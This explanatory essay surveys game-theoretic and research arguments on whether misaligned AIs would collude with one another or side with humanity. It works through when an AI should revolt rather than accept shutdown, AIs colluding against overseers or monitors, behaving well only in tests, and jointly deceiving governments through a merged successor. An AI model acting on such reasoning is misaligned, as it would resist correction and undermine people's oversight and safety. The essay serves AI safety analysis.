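In 1962, the political scientist William Riker proposed a theory of how political parties and states form coalitions. He argued that when players compete for a fixed prize and know each other's strength, they form minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. They have no reason to share the prize with a member they don't need. In the three-player game, this rules out an alliance of all three but allows any pair.

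The choice can be narrowed further by assuming that allies divide their winnings in proportion to their strength. Suppose A has 45 units of strength, B has 35 and humanity has 20, and any pair can beat the remaining player. B would get 44% in an alliance with A but 64% in one with humanity. Humanity would get 31% with A and 36% with B. The two weakest players therefore prefer each other, and A is left out. Being weakest helps humanity here, provided it is still strong enough to help B beat A.

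Riker's theory was about votes, and it fits a struggle among AIs less well. A party with 55 votes always defeats one with 45, but an army with a similar advantage can lose, so cautious players may want more allies than they need. Parliamentary seats stay fixed until the next election, while an AI that seizes a data center can run more copies of itself within hours. A losing party can also try again, but if A and B destroyed humanity, B would face a stronger rival with no possible ally, so B has reason to want humans to survive even if it doesn't care about them.

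Stephen Walt's theory of alliances, published in 1987, is about how states respond to threats. A state balances when it allies with others against the main threat, and bandwagons when it joins the threatening side, hoping for mercy or a share of the spoils. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found that balancing was much more common. Weak states were more likely to bandwagon, particularly if no useful ally was available. In Walt's theory, states judge a threat by how powerful another state is, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem.

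If A were pulling ahead of B, balancing would lead B to side with humanity. But while humans control the data centers and can switch both AIs off, each AI may have more to fear from humans than from the other AI. Balancing would then produce the alliance of AIs that Yudkowsky expects. If humans later lost that control and A became the greater threat, B could then switch to humanity's side.

Some of Walt's measures of threat apply poorly to AIs. Distance hardly matters when an AI can run on servers anywhere. Its intentions may be harder to read than a government's, because it could have learned in training to look harmless.

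A bigger problem is that a superintelligence that won once might not leave its opponents able to form another coalition. Balancing often works because threatened states survive their early mistakes. Austria lost wars to France in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809, but still joined the coalition that defeated Napoleon in 1813.

### When humanity is several players

Each AI would probably begin with human owners and users, some of whom might stay on its side. The choice could then be between A with one group of people and B with another. In the conquest of Mexico, the Tlaxcalans joined Hernán Cortés against their old enemies, the Aztecs. This was a sensible way to balance against the nearest threat. Tlaxcala gained privileges that other towns lacked, but it came under Spanish rule.

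Even people who agree about the danger could fail to act together. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models movements that must decide whether to join forces. A new coalition forms only if all prospective members agree, and each then makes an upfront sacrifice. Players in the model can also be wrong about their situation, so a group might refuse because it underestimates the threat. If ten human groups each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently, a coalition that needed all of them would form only about 35% of the time. Real coalitions can often go ahead without a few holdouts, but an AI considering a human offer would still want to know which humans made it and whether the rest would honour it.

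### Could AIs rally around humanity?

The discussion so far has treated both AIs as wholly indifferent to people. The commenter jacob_cannell challenged *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* by suggesting that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition. He expected humanity to be its Schelling point, a choice that people settle on without discussion because it stands out.

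Suppose, as a simple model, that each AI's ranking of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5 with human values, and that the rest of its ranking consists of errors unrelated to any other AI's. Two such AIs would have a correlation of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. Each would agree with humans more than with any other AI, so human values would be the natural basis for a compromise.

The 2022 argument included the same idea, with an example. One AI wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them and increase it. They could agree to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged. If AIs could prove facts about their goals to each other, the partly aligned ones could find each other more easily.

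This depends heavily on the AIs' errors being unrelated. Suppose similar training gives all the AIs the same flaw, and this flaw weighs as much in their rankings as human values do. Their correlation with each other then rises to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, equal to their correlation with humans. With a larger shared flaw, they would agree with each other more than with people, and their natural compromise would be a version of what people want, distorted by that flaw.

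A correlation across ordinary outcomes may also be a poor guide to the outcome an AI would choose if it could have anything. One participant in the 2022 argument still pictured the AIs killing everyone and dividing up the universe, the only difference being that humans might have liked a little of what the AIs built. The first commenter thought this unrealistic. He expected that among any twenty AIs, some would be at least partly aligned, and that many of their flaws would lead them away from human values only gradually.

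He cited the Second World War as a precedent, arguing that shared values held the democracies together. Another participant pointed out that the Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting in Europe, was not a democracy. The Allied victory is better evidence that a common enemy can hold a coalition together until that enemy is beaten than that shared values can. This would help humans if the common enemy were a misaligned AI, but humans could also be the common enemy.

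### When should a lone AI join a revolt?

A misaligned AI surrounded by cooperative ones has to decide whether to rebel at all. *A Framework for Thinking About AI Power-Seeking* observes that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. The decision to rebel is harder if success is uncertain.

*Defect or Cooperate* works through a case with ten AIs of equal power. One of them, Clippy, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and controls a tenth of the available computers. If it tries to seize the rest, it gets everything with probability F and nothing otherwise. If it cooperates, it ends up with a tenth of everything with probability G, the chance that none of the others succeeds in seizing everything. Clippy should cooperate when G is more than ten times F.

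If the other AIs stop 99% of attempted grabs, F is 0.01 and G is about 0.99. Cooperation is then worth 0.099 and rebellion 0.01. If they stop 90%, the values are 0.09 and 0.1, so rebellion is slightly better. If they stop only half, every AI whose goals permit it should rebel at once. The break-even point is just under 91%. With three equal AIs instead of ten, it would be 75%, because each would have a larger peaceful share to lose. Adding more AIs therefore makes each more tempted to rebel, unless the larger group is also better at catching rebels. A commenter on the essay doubted that the figures mattered much without a clear account of how anyone would disable a rogue AI.

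Clippy compares rebellion with a secure place among its peers, but humans may not offer one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned AI that humans might shut down and derives the threshold at which confronting them has a higher expected utility than complying. The threshold depends partly on how likely a shutdown is and on how much the AI values the future compared with the present (its discount factor).

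A simpler version shows the trade-off between complying and revolting. Suppose an AI gains one unit of utility for each year it runs, values each year 99% as much as the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown every year. Complying is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A successful revolt would end the risk of shutdown and be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the AI should revolt if its chance of success is above roughly 50%. If the yearly chance of shutdown is 5%, complying is worth about 17, and the AI needs only a 17% chance of success. If the risk stays at 1% but the AI values each year only 90% as much as the last, it needs a chance of about 92%. Shutting AIs down more readily therefore makes humans safer from the AIs they catch but gives the others more reason to revolt.

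The calculation changes again if other AIs have already started a revolt. An AI too weak to affect the outcome gets a share *s* if it joins and the revolt succeeds, a reward *c* if it stays loyal and humans win, and nothing otherwise. It should join when *q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *c*, where *q* is the revolt's chance of success. If the rebels offer 10% of everything and humans offer 1%, the AI should join once *q* passes about 9%. If humans match the rebels' offer, *q* must pass 50%.

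But *q* depends on how many AIs join. If each AI expects the others to stay loyal, *q* is low and it does better to stay loyal too, but if each expects the others to rebel, *q* is high and they should all rebel, even though the goals and offers are the same. Loyalties can therefore change very quickly. Romanian soldiers fired on protesters in Bucharest on the night of 21 December 1989, and the army sided with the protesters the next day.

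## How could AIs make promises that other AIs believe?

An AI deciding whether to join a pact has to estimate what the others will do, so an AI that could prove its intentions would make a much better partner. Two superintelligences dividing the universe might not be able to rely, as people do, on reputations, courts or future dealings. Researchers have suggested that AIs could instead let each other read the programs that make their decisions, or hand everything they control to a successor they build together.

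### Programs that read each other

A computer program is a set of instructions that other programs can read. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used this to get cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program to choose their move, and a computer gives each program the other's text before running both.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two files are identical and defects if they differ. If A and B both submit it, with the same payoffs as before, the files match and both players get 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. A has the same reason not to switch. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game whose players submit programs that can read each other's code.

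This cooperation is very fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial difference between two such programs, such as an added comment, makes them defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a world full of different versions to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". AIs from rival companies would almost certainly have different code, so they would need a way to recognize cooperative programs very different from their own.

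### A promise backed by proof

Barasz, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express facts about programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

If the axioms never prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem stuck, like two people who each refuse to go through a door first.

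A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let □P mean "there is a proof of P". By the theorem, if a system containing Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P, meaning "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove outright, which is surprising because the claim seems harmless for any P.

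Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. By the same reasoning, □B → A.
2. So if A and B are each provable, both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
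4. It follows that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. The system can prove step 4 just by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on the programs' exact code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for many that use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues regard it as a formal relative of superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners can expect to choose alike, but a FairBot needs a proof about its opponent rather than an assumption.

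The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a reversed version of FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other will defect.

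FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that does exploit them. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

Humans would do badly against either program. A person can't hand over source code, so FairBot would find no proof that the person will cooperate and would defect against even an honest human. A group of AIs that all used FairBot would therefore cooperate with one another but not with humans, much as Yudkowsky predicts.

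The original FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer could do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots that search only up to a large enough limit still cooperate. That search would still take far too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out how such programs behave by proving theorems about them, and checked the theorems in the proof assistant Lean. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code in about two months, so AIs can already help with this kind of reasoning about very small programs.

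A limited FairBot may also defect against an opponent that would have cooperated. For example, the opponent might cooperate only because its own search for some proof failed. Proving that the search failed may take a longer proof than the search allowed, so FairBot could reach its own length limit before finding one and defect. Whether this happens depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

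### Running the other program

Instead of using proofs, a program could run its opponent to see what it does. But if programs A and B both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) ends this regress with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

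When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts 20 runs on average before one of them cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. Cooperating would have earned it 3, so it has no reason to defect. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and proof-based FairBots also cooperate with each other, so two AIs wouldn't need to choose the same method in advance.

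The method works less well in larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. Each run would then start an average of 1.9 more (2 × 0.95), and the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). The twenty superintelligences in Yudkowsky's picture would have to solve it before they could trust each other this way.

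### Can anyone read a neural network?

These results concern programs of a few lines, while the neural networks behind today's AIs have billions of numerical parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one network can't simply read another's parameters. Processing them would take an enormous amount of computation, and they show little about how the network behaves, partly because very different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

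Paul Christiano, who helped write the FairBot paper, doubts that reading each other's code will matter much for early cooperation between AIs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, he argues that early systems will be so messy that AIs will mostly have to judge each other by behaviour, with much the same tools people use. If he is right, AIs would at first have only a small advantage over humans in making deals. His argument is weaker for superintelligences, which might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but their partners would then need to verify the redesign.

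Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write their strategies as ordinary code, which other models can read. An AI could similarly delegate a decision to a short, readable program, even if the AI itself were unreadable. But the AI would be bound only in what the program controls. For example, an AI that let a simple program manage a shared data center could still attack its partner from somewhere else.

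The partner also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. In Tennenholtz's game, a trusted computer receives both programs and runs them unchanged. Two rival superintelligences would have to find or build such a computer, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading code achieves nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. Each can then switch from cooperating to defecting without provoking a response, so both do. Testing an AI's behaviour has the same weakness if the AI can tell tests from real situations, because it can behave well in every test and then defect in a real situation.

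A partial view may be enough, though. In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs varying amounts of information about their opponents. They measured transparency by how much this information reduced a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity. Each program also had a caution level, the minimum probability it had to assign to facing a suitable partner before it would cooperate.

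| Caution level | Least transparency at which full cooperation was stable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

These figures are for information about how programs behave. With information about how similar their code was, the threshold at 50% caution fell to 7%. The change at each threshold was abrupt. At 80% caution and 47% transparency, every stable outcome was mutual defection, but at 48% transparency every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

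The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, so they don't predict when real AIs would start to trust each other. The more informative result is the pattern that an AI with little to lose could cooperate on a vague impression of its partner, while one risking everything would want near certainty. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AIs colluding against their overseers, and they suggest controlling what AIs can learn about each other as a possible safety measure.

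### Experiments with language models

Language models can already predict fairly well what a simple strategy will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name was replaced with a random string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

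Newer models are much better at coding, so these scores probably understate what AIs can do now. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader. An AI checking a rival's code would have to consider that the rival might have designed it to look cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each run had ten stages of ten rounds. After each stage, each model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

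The programs themselves could also read the opponent's current code while playing. They did this most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the models relied more on adapting to what the opponent had done before. The researchers then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest agents or the deceptive ones could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can harm each other by taking the other's coins, the pure score-maximizers always won.

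Visible code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, and some of the cooperation that did appear may have come from repeated play. Simple strategies like Tit for Tat did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without reading any code. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether AIs could trust each other in a single high-stakes decision.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) comes closer to testing a one-off promise. Each player is a short document in plain English that describes when to share 60 units equally with another player and when to keep them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the player with the units would do. The recipient has no say, but every player also takes a turn as recipient, and its document is visible then too.

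The best of nine strategies was "share if and only if the other would share with me", which scored 59.1 points in total. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other language models agreed with the main judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the results didn't depend much on which model was the judge.

Plain English may work better than code in some ways. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's source, and the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. But the plain-English players in Glass's game had help from a judge. When two players each share only if the other would, their documents are equally consistent with both sharing and both taking. Players would otherwise have to settle on an outcome themselves, but the judge chose sharing for them. It also made every player act on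 its published document, so nobody could promise one thing and do another.

Enforcement made a large difference in another experiment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a small board, paying for its coloured squares with chips. The models could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, they broke 32% of them. The rate varied from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, and players broke some of the promises because they had run out of chips.

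The researchers then let the models negotiate a contract before play began. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, the results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in code, which the game enforced | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts failed even though they covered about as many squares as the coded ones. Models with ordinary-language contracts tended to think they had already done enough and turned down further trades they needed.

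Models also seem willing to accept binding agreements when offered them. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tested language models in several social dilemmas, the agents unanimously approved at least one proposed contract or mediator in 70% to 90% of cases. The software running the game enforced the agreements, though, so the results suggest that AIs would make good use of a trustworthy enforcer if they had one.

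### Merging into one successor

Two AIs could merge into a single successor instead of enforcing a contract forever. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares this to the choice two companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests. Merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because AIs could build a successor with no separate interests to pursue.

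Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 60% and 40% of their combined strength, and these are also their chances of winning a war against each other. The war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they instead merge into a successor that divides its efforts in proportion to their strength, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. Both do better because they avoid the damage.

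The usual proposal is for the successor to maximize a weighted sum of the parents' utilities:

*U* = *w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>

Setting *w* to 0.6 produces the 60–40 split only if the parents have certain attitudes to risk. If each parent's utility is the logarithm of its share, the successor does best by dividing resources 60–40. If utility is proportional to the share, each unit of resources adds 0.6 to the sum when spent on A's goal and 0.4 when spent on B's, so the successor would spend everything on A's goal. B would foresee this and refuse to merge.

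The parents could solve this with a lottery that gives the successor A's goal with 60% probability and B's with 40%, which is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B in expectation. But they would have to hand over their resources before the draw, because if B lost while it still had its forces, it would rather fight a war worth 0.32 to it than get nothing.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) concludes from cases like this that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. Under standard decision theory, a rational agent never prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to getting the better one for certain. But a coin flip may be the only arrangement both AIs would accept, so they might want a successor that prefers it. If they flip the coin before building the successor, the successor doesn't need to be irrational.

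Disagreements about facts complicate the mixture too. If A expects a technology to work and B expects it to fail, both may prefer a successor that gives more weight to whichever of them turns out to be right, since each expects to be right.

Merging could solve the commitment problem that arises when power is shifting. An AI that expects to become weaker could merge now, on terms that reflect its current strength. After the merger, the AI that had been gaining power would have no independent forces with which to demand better terms.

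Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues include a merger of this kind in one ending of their scenario *AI 2027* (2025). A misaligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese AI jointly design a successor called Consensus-1. Their governments believe it will keep the peace and can't tell that the AIs made the deal for their own benefit.

A real merger would still require a lot of trust. Each parent would have to check the successor for back doors and confirm that the other hadn't kept a hidden reserve. Transferring resources in small steps could reduce the risk, because neither would gain much by cheating at any step. Today's language models also have no explicit utility function to put into a weighted sum. They could negotiate a description of compromise goals and train a successor to pursue it, but this would be less exact, and people could attempt something similar.

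### Agreeing on one bargain

Even if AIs could verify each other's promises perfectly, they would still have to choose which deal to make. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such outcome has B always cooperating while A defects half the time, so A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B dislikes this arrangement, but if B changed its program, A's program would defect and leave B with at most 1. Mutual defection is also stable, because a player facing a program that always defects can't do better than defect.

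Populations of programs can sometimes settle on a good outcome by trial and error. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight fully transparent programs, letting the more successful ones become more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. A few superintelligences making one irreversible decision would have no such chance to learn.

Two programs can also cooperate with most others but clash with each other over what counts as good behaviour, as happened in Glass's tournament. One strategy took from anyone who shared with exploiters, including programs that always shared. Another protected these unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who took from them, so the two strategies took from each other. In simulations from 2,000 random starting points, unconditional sharers disappeared in about 80% of cases and survived under protection in the rest. AIs that could all read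 and trust each other might therefore still treat a defenceless third party very differently, depending on which norm they had adopted.

The same difficulty affects the 60–40 merger. War is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. Dividing everything in proportion to strength gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Splitting the gain from avoiding war equally is also reasonable, and gives them 0.58 and 0.42.

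The equal-gains rule also rewards B for making war more destructive. If a war would destroy half of everything instead of a fifth, fighting would be worth 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B, and B's share of the merger would rise from 0.42 to 0.45. B might therefore build weapons it never intends to use, to get better terms.

Suppose A commits to accepting no less than 0.6, and B, without having seen A's program, commits to accepting no less than 0.42. The demands add up to 1.02, so no deal can satisfy both, and the AIs will fight even if each can read the other's code perfectly. B could write its program to accept a little less whenever the demands conflict, but if A learned of this before choosing its program, A would have a reason to demand more.

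## What could keep AIs from allying?

Conflicting demands could keep two AIs from allying even if they trusted each other completely. AIs might also never get as far as discussing a deal, because they don't know who their potential allies are or have no way to reach them.

### Conspiracies among strangers

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that an AI trying to deceive its users would need the cooperation of any other AIs that check its answers. His argument covers systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks, some of them at a superintelligent level, and any of these might try to deceive. Drexler, who restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), lists the conditions that make such cooperation easier or harder.

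| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
| the plot can survive some defectors | a single defector ruins it |
| the AIs have similar histories and goals | their histories and goals differ |
| any AI can communicate with any other | information flows only through a few limited channels |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a one-off decision and sees little |
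| they all know these facts about their situation | they lack shared knowledge of it |

Developers have ordinary reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column. Several different systems competing to answer a question will probably produce a better answer than a single system, and a system that approaches each question afresh gives more stable results.

An invented example shows how much the first two rows matter. Suppose that twenty AIs must all keep quiet for a plot to work, that they would then split the universe equally, and that humans would give any honest AI 1% of it. One of the twenty thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of joining. If it joins, the plot has a 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or 13.5%, chance of success, so joining is worth 0.135 × 5%, or about 0.7% of the universe. That is less than the 1% for honesty, so an AI whose utility is proportional to its share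 should stay honest. With only two AIs, joining would be worth 0.9 × 50% = 45%.

However, the result for twenty AIs is sensitive to how likely each thinks the others are to join. If each thought that each of the others had a 93% chance of joining, joining would be worth slightly more than 1%, and all twenty should join. Copies of one AI could be even more confident, because each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion it does. Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, people should treat any number of copies as a single source.

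Adding more AIs doesn't always make an alliance less likely. When Drexler posted his argument on LessWrong in 2022, a commenter objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because large ones make coups easier. A coup needs only some of the circle to join. If each member has an independent 20% chance of backing a coup that needs five people, the chance of enough support is about 3% in a circle of ten and 98% in a circle of fifty. Drexler replied that defectors make large human conspiracies harder, and that deliberate diversity could almost guarantee that AIs fail to align with each other. His reply works for a plot that one honest critic can foil by exposing it. But a coup is closer to an armed takeover, which a few loyal AIs might report without being able to stop.

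In the same discussion, Yudkowsky replied to Drexler by defending his own prediction that twenty superintelligences would cooperate. He argued that they wouldn't need to talk, because each could consider the range of minds the others might have and cooperate if enough of those minds seemed likely to do the same. If humans could model superintelligences well enough to join in, he added, they might as well negotiate with a single AI.

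Drexler was arguing against the claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, so he needed only one workable arrangement in which they wouldn't. He wanted something closer to a theorem before anyone dismissed a promising approach. Yudkowsky agreed that some possible sets of superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but he cared about which minds people could actually produce with current training methods.

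They also disagreed about what an isolated superintelligence would work out for itself. Drexler considered the worst case, in which each AI infers from scraps of information that others like it exist. He argued that an AI this clever would also infer that some of the others were very different from it and had the job of catching it, so it would see that collusion was risky. In the example of the twenty AIs, the outcome depends on whether such reasoning leaves each AI 90% or 93% sure of the others. Neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky gives a way to estimate this confidence for real systems.

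David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, finds Drexler's case convincing for large groups of carefully arranged systems. But in an unconstrained game between two AIs, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they become more capable. The arithmetic above supports him, since colluding with a second AI offers a much larger share and requires predicting only one more mind.

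Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak general AIs might not cooperate, but asked what people could do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed first using the weaker AIs to plan and build strong defences, so that any scheming by stronger systems would have limited effect. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on the defenders having enough time and on governments agreeing to use it.

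Nate Soares doubted that useful intelligence could be divided up this way. He expected that either the parts would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain a general intelligence with all the usual dangers. Drexler answered that his argument does not limit how intelligent each part can be.

Commercial AI has so far developed differently from what Drexler described. A few companies each run enormous numbers of copies of a few general models, which puts the copies in the left-hand column on similarity. Users also increasingly want agents that remember past work and talk to each other. Collusion may still be avoidable, but ordinary business incentives look less likely to prevent it than Drexler hoped.

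The traits in the right-hand column would also make it hard for AIs to cooperate with people on anything beyond the task at hand. An AI that starts every conversation afresh can't remember a promise, and one that knows little about its situation can't judge whether an offer is genuine.

### Training AIs to compete

Paul Christiano thinks that developers could get AIs to oppose each other even if the AIs had good reasons to cooperate. He worked out much of the argument in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), with an example about stealing cookies. Two agents can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent steps in, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1.

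If two agents both steal cookies and both look away, each gets a point a day. However, each always gains by stopping the other, which seems to rule out any theft. Christiano describes several ways they could still collude, including binding commitments, repeated meetings, reading each other's reasoning, or just reasoning alike. Someone who blocks one of these routes may well have missed another, which is why many researchers treat collusion as the natural outcome.

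Christiano's reply depends on how developers train most modern AIs. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a system so that it would have scored better on the cases it has just seen. When an agent in training sees a theft, stepping in scores 1 and looking away scores 0, so training strengthens the habit of stepping in. If training rewards only the immediate result, the other agent's revenge tomorrow doesn't affect the score.

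In well-behaved cases, there is a mathematical guarantee. Let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the system in round *i*, *B<sub>i</sub>* the situation it faces and *s* its score. For any fixed alternative system *f′*, over *N* rounds,

Σ *s*(*f<sub>i</sub>*, *B<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ Σ *s*(*f′*, *B<sub>i</sub>*) − *R*(*N*)

*R*(*N*), called the regret, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *N*. Suppose it is the square root of *N*. Over 10,000 attempted thefts, a system that always stepped in would score 10,000, so the trained system must score at least 9,900, which means it failed to step in at most 100 times. The comparison uses the situations that actually came up, so an agent gets no credit for any goodwill its restraint earned from the other agent.

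The guarantee holds only for convex problems, in which a series of small improvements can't get stuck far from the best solution, and training a large neural network isn't one. Christiano also considers that training might produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which then colludes even though training didn't reward collusion. He warns against combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals and expecting them to do anything except pursue some mixture of those goals. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences are such agents, so the 2015 argument is mainly about how to avoid creating them.

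Christiano returned to the subject in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues there that Yudkowsky's case against having AIs check each other needs two claims to be true at once:

1. The AIs will cooperate with each other.
2. None of the activities that people can verify, and so train AIs to do well, will make the AIs an effective check on each other.

If the first claim is false, the AIs may expose each other for their own reasons. If the second is false, developers can keep searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, whatever it would prefer to do. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky switches between the claims, so that he seems to answer doubts about one by supporting the other. If the claims were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be only a 49% chance that both were true.

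The claims probably aren't independent, though, because the second is more likely if the first is true. An AI that wants to cooperate with other AIs, and understands that it is in training, has a reason to compete convincingly until it gets a real chance to act. Training can select only for behaviour in the situations it includes, and developers can't include a real chance to take over the world. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, AIs with many different motives would score well in training to keep their influence.

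He is more hopeful that training will keep working as AIs become more capable. He compares it to animal breeding and suggests that if people had been bred for friendliness, they would probably be friendly across the present range of human ability. He thinks careful breeding might fail, but only far beyond that range. Superintelligences are far beyond it by definition, so his argument is stronger for the AIs that come before them. He also says he may have misunderstood what Yudkowsky was arguing against.

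Unlike Drexler's obstacle, this one needn't interfere with cooperation between AIs and humans. Developers could in principle reward an AI both for competing with other AIs and for helping people. The risk is that the AI learns to compete with anyone it deals with, including people.

### Would an AI trust its own successor?

AIs may also fear each other for the reasons that people fear AI. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would have good reason not to build a more capable version of itself. He reasons that the new version might have different goals and be strong enough to harm its creator in pursuing them.

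An AI that copies its goal to a successor can still end up competing with that successor if the goal refers to the AI itself. A successor told to maximize the number of paperclips it makes would compete with its creator for the same steel.

Even AIs trained to maximize the same count of paperclips might not ally, because AIs can learn goals that differ from the ones their training rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were now useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips by bending metal might come to value the bending. A better successor might discover casting and come to value that instead. It would then use the first AI's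 steel to cast paperclips that the first AI doesn't care about.

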